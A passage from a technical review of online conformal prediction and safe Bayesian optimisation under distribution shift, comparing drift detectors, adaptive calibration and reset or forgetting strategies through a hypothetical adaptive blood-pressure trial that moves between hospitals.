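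With the coefficients Grava and Vrins chose, the change raised the expected squared error of an unchanged model from about 0.25 to about 148. The gap between the last two rows in the first 100 steps is roughly the error such a model would add in four steps, so the alarm probably came almost at once. A move between hospitals would be much harder to detect. Grava and Vrins tuned the detector on streams with the same kind of change. They did not test a regular schedule, and they measured prediction error instead of coverage. Their model keeps learning between alarms, so its errors are not exchangeable even without drift. They acknowledge that the usual limit on false alarms then fails.

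Their backward search is still useful to a trial that refreshes regularly. If the alarm comes 40 patients after a change, refreshing on every second patient will already have supplied about 20 baseline outcomes from the new population. The learner can use these to shorten the pause that follows.

In their "fixed training schedule", Vovk and colleagues set the next retraining date in advance and bring it forward only on strong evidence of a change. They run three martingales on different splits of the training data and retrain early only if at least two raise an alarm. Each martingale has a false alarm probability of at most 1%, so the probability that two or more are wrong is at most 1.5%. They use one such three-martingale detector for early changes and another for late changes, so the total false alarm probability is at most 3%. An organisation can then plan for the scheduled date and will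 rarely have to retrain early because of a false alarm.

### Choosing refresh steps at random

Under strict alternation, every refresh could fall on the same kind of patient if, for example, a clinic sees new referrals and returning patients in turn. Doctors who know the next patient will get standard care might also choose whom to enrol. Picking refresh steps at random, at the same average rate, avoids both problems.

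*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for a learner in almost the same position. At each step the learner either issues a prediction set or asks for the true label, and it never finds out whether the sets it issued contained the true label. Each label it asks for shows how every candidate threshold would have performed on that case. The learner divides each threshold's result by the probability of asking, which makes its running estimates correct on average, and then favours the thresholds with the best estimates.

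Over T steps, the method needs to ask on only a fraction of about T^(−1/3), which is 22% of steps when T is 100 and 10% when T is 1,000. Its expected coverage then falls short of the target by at most the same order, for any sequence of cases fixed in advance, including one with concept shift. Varying the rate of asking in response to past data provably cannot improve the worst-case guarantee, so an alarm can help only if the changes have structure it can exploit.

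The guarantee is too loose for a trial. With 11 candidate thresholds, the theorem allows a shortfall of about 88 percentage points at T = 100, and the allowed shortfall drops below 1 point only after about 69 million steps. The guarantee also applies only to average coverage over the whole run. The trial can still use the design, which makes random refreshes at a rate that can fall as the run gets longer.

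### Who gives up a new treatment

A refresh step uses one experimental run in the chemical simulator of Avery and colleagues. In the film test, it shows someone a popular film instead of an obscure one. In the blood-pressure trial, it gives a patient the treatment they would have had outside the trial, so they lose the chance of a better drug if the new one works but avoid the harm if it doesn't.

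In many conventional trials, half the participants accept the same terms because they are in a control group. Patients chosen at random for a refresh can serve as a control group too, so their outcomes also help measure the drug's effect. The other drawback is that future patients wait longer for the result, because the learner tries fewer treatments. Refreshing too rarely shifts the risk to patients on new treatments, whose safety then depends on an outdated bound.

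### Seeing how patients respond

Refresh steps also reveal concept shift, which covariates alone cannot show. An example is the effect of unrecorded kidney disease at Hospital B. Because the schedule does not depend on perceived risk, the patients in these steps are a fair sample, as they are during a pause on standard care.

The size of each prediction error is more informative than whether the bound missed. Suppose standard care starts lowering blood pressure by 5 mmHg more than the model predicts, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. The miss rate of a 1% bound rises to about 3.4%, so 25 refresh outcomes would contain fewer than one miss on average. But the average of 25 errors has a standard error of 2 mmHg, which makes a shift of 5 mmHg fairly easy to see. Collecting 25 outcomes takes 50 patients if the learner refreshes every second step, and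 250 if it refreshes every tenth.

Baseline outcomes can also show that a change in the inputs is harmless. Dasari examined 590,000 card transactions in which 190 of 428 features had shifted by the second half, yet the fraud model did not get consistently worse. An alarm on the inputs would still have triggered reweighting. The errors were a poor trigger too, because fraud was as rare as misses of a 1% bound, so rare that ADWIN used its whole retraining budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations.

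A trial that refreshes its calibration set only after an alarm on the covariates would never collect the outcomes that reveal a concept shift. It needs to take some baseline steps on a schedule, even while the inputs look stable, and it can take more when an alarm goes off.

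## Choosing between resetting and forgetting when the kind of change is unknown

Refresh steps give the learner recent outcomes, but it still has to decide how far back to trust its records. After a jump it should drop everything from the old population, and under drift it should forget a little at every step. Avery and colleagues have a separate algorithm for each case, and they concede that the user must know, or be able to detect, which kind of change is happening. They call this unfortunate because the method they build on, by Zhang and colleagues, works without this knowledge.

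Preparing for the wrong kind of change can leave the calibration poorly matched to current patients. Suppose the designers prepare for drift, with a decay factor of 0.995 and a refresh every second step, but the whole trial moves to Hospital B after patient 50. If the hospital started with 500 older records, the records from Hospital B have only about 15% of the calibration weight at patient 100. If the designers instead prepare for a jump but recruitment slides from one hospital to the other, a pause of 43 patients measures the average mix over that period. When the search resumes, this average understates the share of old patients by about 11 percentage points, and the error grows with every further patient.

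### Rounds, a scan and a restart

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen) proposes one method, DriftOCP, for both changepoints and gradual drift. DriftOCP treats the data as unchanging until the bound's misses suggest a change, then starts again. It needs the true outcome after every step and a prediction model trained on separate data.

The method divides the run into rounds of 3, 9, 27, 81 steps and so on. At the start of each round, it computes the margin from the previous round's scores and keeps that margin until the round ends. If no alarm sounds, the calibration set grows with the run and holds between about two ninths and two thirds of the data since the last restart.

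After each outcome, DriftOCP looks back over the current round from every possible starting point. For the stretch between each starting point and the present, it computes

|misses − promised misses| / √(length of the stretch)

The division puts short and long stretches on the same scale, because chance variation in a count grows with the square root of the number of cases. If any of these values exceeds a threshold, DriftOCP goes back to a round of three steps, keeps the old margin during that round, and then calibrates only on data from after the alarm.

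A single running total from the start of the round would overlook some changes, because good and bad periods cancel out. For example, a bound with a promised miss rate of 10% might miss for 5% of the first 200 patients in a round and 30% of the next 50, perhaps because a mild season gives way to a hard one. The table gives the expected values, and the threshold is 1.

| Patients counted | Misses minus promised misses | Value of the test |
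|---|---|---|
| 1 to 200 | −10 | 0.71 |
| 1 to 226 | −4.8 | 0.32 |
| 1 to 250 | 0 | 0 |
| 201 to 226 | 5.2 | 1.02 |

The running total stays below the threshold and is back at zero after patient 250. The scan raises the alarm 26 patients into the bad period, because one of its starting points is patient 201.

In their experiments, Liang, Ren and Chen use a threshold of 4, which is about 13 standard deviations for a miss rate of 10%. If the bound failed every time, the alarm would sound after 20 steps. It would typically take more than 1,000 steps to detect the move to Hospital B, which raises the miss rate from 10% to 22.5%. Their theorem requires a threshold that starts at about 28 and rises during the run. With that threshold, DriftOCP could not have raised an alarm in the 10,000 steps of their experiments, even if every interval had missed.

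### What the regret bounds promise

Liang, Ren and Chen judge a method by its regret. At each step they take the probability that the interval covers the outcome, given the past data, and measure how far it is from the promised probability. The regret is the expected sum of these distances over the run, so too much coverage in one period cannot make up for too little in another.

Over T steps with N changepoints, DriftOCP's regret is at most of order √((N+1)T), up to logarithmic factors. A rough calculation explains this rate. The coverage of a margin computed from m scores is typically off by about 1/√m, and these errors add up to about √L over L steps without a change. N changepoints divide the run into N + 1 such stretches, and the total is largest when the stretches are equally long, which gives (N+1) × √(T/(N+1)) = √((N+1)T).

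Under smooth drift, the regret is at most of order

√T + KS^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

where KS is the sum of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances between the score distributions at each step and the next. The second term reflects the same trade-off as the choice of a decay rate. If the distribution moves by δ per step, the latest m scores give a sampling error of about 1/√m and a drift error of about δm. The two are equal when m is about δ^(−2/3), so the error per step is about δ^(1/3). With δ = KS/T, the errors over T steps add up to KS^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

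Liang, Ren and Chen also prove that no method that sets its margin from past scores can do better in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors. This includes methods designed for a known number of changepoints or a known amount of drift, so over a long run, not knowing the kind of change does little harm. The proof does not cover methods that also use covariates, so reweighting might beat this limit when only the covariates shift.

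A trial of 100 patients is too short to benefit. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, one changepoint in 100 steps gives an average error of √(2/100), or about 14 percentage points, while the baseline bound guarantees a miss rate of 1%.

The experiments used simulated streams of 10,000 steps, a target of 90% and a random forest trained once on 500 cases. In one stream, the standard deviation of the noise jumped from 0.5 to 2 at step 4,000 and to 3.5 at step 7,000. In another, the average outcome rose steadily by 20. In a third, the standard deviation of the noise grew smoothly from 1 to 9. The last stream did not change.

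DriftOCP was compared with adaptive conformal inference (Gibbs and Candès) under five step-size rules. Large fixed steps followed the changes but made the margin fluctuate when nothing was changing. Small or shrinking steps were steadier but lagged, most of all after jumps. The best rule differed between streams, but DriftOCP came close to the best rule in every stream with the same threshold of 4.

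The jumps in this test were severe. With a perfect prediction model, the first one would raise the miss rate from 10% to about 68%, and the scan would typically detect that rise in about 48 steps. Another test, with changepoints at steps 3,333 and 6,667, compared a fixed prediction model with one that kept learning. The fixed model, the kind the trial uses, had wider intervals and less steady coverage after the changes.

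### Adjusting after every outcome

Adaptive conformal inference needs no detector and no model of the change. Gibbs and Candès replace the promised miss rate ε with a working rate εₜ, which they update after each outcome:

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ (ε − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the working rate, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it slightly. Once the working rate is below zero, the interval is unlimited and cannot miss, so the rate has to rise again. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates then gives, for any data,

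|share of misses − ε| ≤ (max(ε₁, 1 − ε₁) + γ) / (γT)

Gibbs and Candès applied the method to the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a step size of 0.005 and a target coverage of 90%, and it did well on all of them. They show four stocks on which a fixed miss rate clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, whose volatility it did not cover during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage over two-year periods stayed within the range expected by chance.

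For a strict bound, the guarantee takes effect slowly. With ε = 0.01 and the same step size, the limit falls to one percentage point only after 19,900 steps. Three misses in quick succession would push the working rate below zero and make the bound infinite for about 97 steps. A smaller step size would avoid this but make the method react more slowly. Gibbs and Candès show that the best step size depends on how fast the ideal working rate moves, so the user still has to guess the speed of the change, though not its kind.

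Bounds can have perfect average coverage and still be useless, as with the predictor that issues infinite and empty intervals on a fixed schedule. Liang, Ren and Chen describe a random version, which issues an empty set with probability 10% and an unlimited one otherwise. In the trial, the equivalent would be to set the bound at minus infinity for a random 1% of patients, so that any treatment would pass, and at plus infinity for everyone else, so that no new treatment would.

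This trick shows up in the regret when the promised miss rate is 10%, because the method's average error is then 18 percentage points per step. At 1%, the average error is only about 2 points, and a bound that is always infinite has an even lower error of 1 point, even though it approves no new treatment. Anyone running a trial with a strict bound therefore also has to track how often new treatments pass.

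### When outcomes arrive only on some steps

DriftOCP and adaptive conformal inference both adjust based on their misses, which the trial can observe only on standard-care steps. The problem is common, since most online conformal methods for arbitrarily changing data assume that the true label arrives at every step, according to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026).

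Some extensions allow for missing outcomes. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) updates the working rate only when an outcome arrives and divides the step size by the probability of seeing it, so each step is twice as large if half of the outcomes arrive. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes the same correction.

*Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) bounds the remaining error of such a method after T steps by B/(ηT) + 1/(pT), where B is the largest margin, η is the step size and p is the probability of seeing an outcome. With margins of up to 40 mmHg, a step size of 1 mmHg and p = 1/2, the bound is 42/T, which falls to one percentage point after 4,200 steps.

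The correction works only if every step has some chance of revealing the baseline outcome. Random refresh steps meet this condition, but strict alternation does not, because a patient whose turn it is to get a new treatment has no chance of revealing that outcome.

Without the correction, the method can look well calibrated when it is not. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) shows this in 20,000-step simulations where the system's choice of action determined which outcomes it recorded. Uncorrected adaptive conformal inference kept the miss rate for recorded outcomes almost exactly on target. But its coverage of the outcomes that would have occurred if everyone had received a given action got worse as the shift grew, while a weighted version stayed close to the ideal. A learner that updated its bound from the patients it had sent back to standard care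 would risk the same error.

DriftOCP's test could run on refresh outcomes alone. Liang, Ren and Chen do not consider missing outcomes, so the following figures are inferred from their formulas. With a refresh every second step, each step of the test takes two patients. At a threshold of 4 and a promised miss rate of 1%, the alarm would take 17 refresh outcomes, or 34 patients, even if the bound always failed. If the bound failed half the time, the alarm would take about 134 patients.

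A threshold of 1 suits rare misses better. Two misses among three successive refresh outcomes would then raise the alarm, as would three among eight. Over 50 refresh outcomes, the chance of a false alarm is about 1%, if we ignore the breaks between rounds. If a change halfway through a 100-patient trial made the bound fail for one patient in five, the test would have roughly a three in four chance of detecting it. If the miss rate rose from 1% to only 3.5%, the chance of detection would be about 6%.

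DriftOCP's restart is less suitable than its test. After the first round of three outcomes, the margin at ε = 0.01 is the highest of the three scores, and the next patient's score exceeds it a quarter of the time. After the round of nine, the next score still exceeds the margin 10% of the time. During the rounds of 9 and 27 refresh steps, 36 patients would get new treatments, and the bound would fail for about five of them, compared with 0.36 at the promised rate of 1%.

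Setting the unknown score to plus infinity would restore the guarantee, but the bound would be infinite until the end of a round with at least 99 outcomes. The first such round has 243 steps and ends after 363 refresh outcomes, or 726 patients. Instead, the trial could use the scan as its alarm and pause to rebuild the calibration set.

### The learner's models of new treatments

The learner's Gaussian process models of the objective and the constraint also become outdated. All of Avery and colleagues' algorithms update these models with the same routine, which adds each new result to the history and never removes or down-weights old ones.

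Even if the baseline bound is correct for the next patient, the model still uses the results from before the change. Suppose 20 patients at Hospital A received a certain dose, with an average constraint value of 6 mmHg. The model starts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 for each dose, and individual results vary with a standard deviation of 5. After the 20 results, it estimates the dose's value at 5.9 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Recalibrating the bound changes neither number, so the dose stays in the safe set even if its true average at Hospital B is −4.

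With the correct bound, the learner can count the violations that follow. Six in a row restrict it to its initial safe actions for 27 steps. But the model still estimates the dose's value at 3.7, because the 20 old results outweigh the six new ones. Once the tally drops below 1, the learner treats the dose as safe again. If it chooses the dose, the next violation restricts it to those initial actions for about 31 more steps. The limit on violations holds, but this cycle could take up most of the trial's time at Hospital B.

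Recomputing the constraint values of patients treated between the change and the alarm would not solve this, because the 20 old results were correct for the patients at Hospital A. Covariates can help. Avery and colleagues gave their models extra inputs that described the context, such as the features of each film viewer. A model with age as an input can separate the results of young and old patients, but it cannot separate patients by a kidney disease that nobody recorded.

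### Clearing the history or letting it fade

Brunzema, von Rohr and colleagues (2022), in *Event-triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, clear the history when a new result contradicts it. Their method, ET-GP-UCB, searches for the best action as if the objective were fixed. After each step it checks whether

|result − prediction| > √ρ × σ + w

where σ is the model's standard deviation for the action it has just tried and w is an allowance for noise. Both ρ and w grow slowly with the time since the last reset. If the difference exceeds this limit, the method deletes all its data except the latest result.

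ET-GP-UCB does not require the user to estimate the speed of change. Its theory assumes that new random variation replaces a constant but unknown fraction of the objective at each step. Regret here means the shortfall from the best available action. Under lasting change, total regret generally grows in proportion to the length of the run, so *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) treats the average shortfall at a given drift rate as the proper target. ET-GP-UCB's regret bound also grows in proportion to time and depends on the rate of change.

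In tests by Brunzema and colleagues, these resets always did better than resets at fixed intervals. A model that gradually forgot did best on synthetic data when given the true rate of change, but fell behind when given the wrong rate. ET-GP-UCB had the lowest regret in two more realistic tests, finding the warmest of 46 temperature sensors every ten minutes and controlling a simulated cart and pole after friction suddenly rose by a factor of 2.5.

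The method has no safety constraint. It tests each result separately, so a series of moderately bad results never triggers a reset. In the dose example, a reset requires a result about 27 mmHg from the prediction, but the move to Hospital B shifts results by only about 10 mmHg, so the chance of a reset is less than one in a thousand per patient. The method also cannot detect a change in the effect of a dose that nobody is receiving.

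*Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) adds a safety constraint and, after a reset, returns to a backup controller, which is the equivalent of standard care in the trial. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024) object in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* that such an event trigger may not fire reliably during a change.

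The TVSafeOpt method needs no trigger. Its models treat two results as related only if they are close in both time and action, so old results gradually lose influence. The method also subtracts a margin L(t), the most a constraint value can change in one step, before accepting an action as safe. The safe set can therefore shrink, whereas SafeOpt continues to treat its initial actions as safe.

With high probability, every action in TVSafeOpt's safe set is safe at every step. This guarantee requires the designers to know L(t), a similar limit on the difference between neighbouring actions, and a suitable model with a limit on the function's complexity. Because such limits are hard to estimate, Li and colleagues also provide a practical version that updates the safe set without them, but the guarantee does not cover this version.

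The margin works for gradual drift but not for unexpected jumps. With β = 2, the dose in the example has a pessimistic value of 3.7 mmHg before the move. If constraint values can change by at most 0.1 mmHg per step, the dose can stay in the safe set for about 36 steps without a new result. To allow for a jump of 10 mmHg, L(t) must be at least 10 at that step, which immediately removes the dose from the safe set. The designers can raise L(t) when a move is planned, but to cover an unannounced move they would have to keep it at 10 throughout, because they don't know when the move will happen. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, use a similar model for planetary rovers and explicitly exclude hazards that appear suddenly between steps.

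Li and colleagues tested TVSafeOpt on a simulated station of three gas compressors with changing demand and wear. Its safe sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe actions than SafeOpt's, but they covered 40% less of the truly safe region, and its regret was 74.9% higher. On a synthetic problem whose safe region moved back and forth smoothly, TVSafeOpt's regret was 77.3% lower than SafeOpt's. The method stops if the safe set becomes empty. The blood-pressure trial would not have to stop, because standard care always satisfies the trial's constraint.

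Clearing the history creates another risk in Avery and colleagues' algorithm. While the tally is zero, the learner uses only a dose's predicted value to decide whether it is safe. After a reset, a model with a starting mean of zero predicts exactly zero for a dose unrelated to any remaining result, and zero counts as safe. Designers who reset the constraint model should therefore also raise the tally. Raising it cannot break the limit on counted violations, since a higher tally only makes the learner more cautious.
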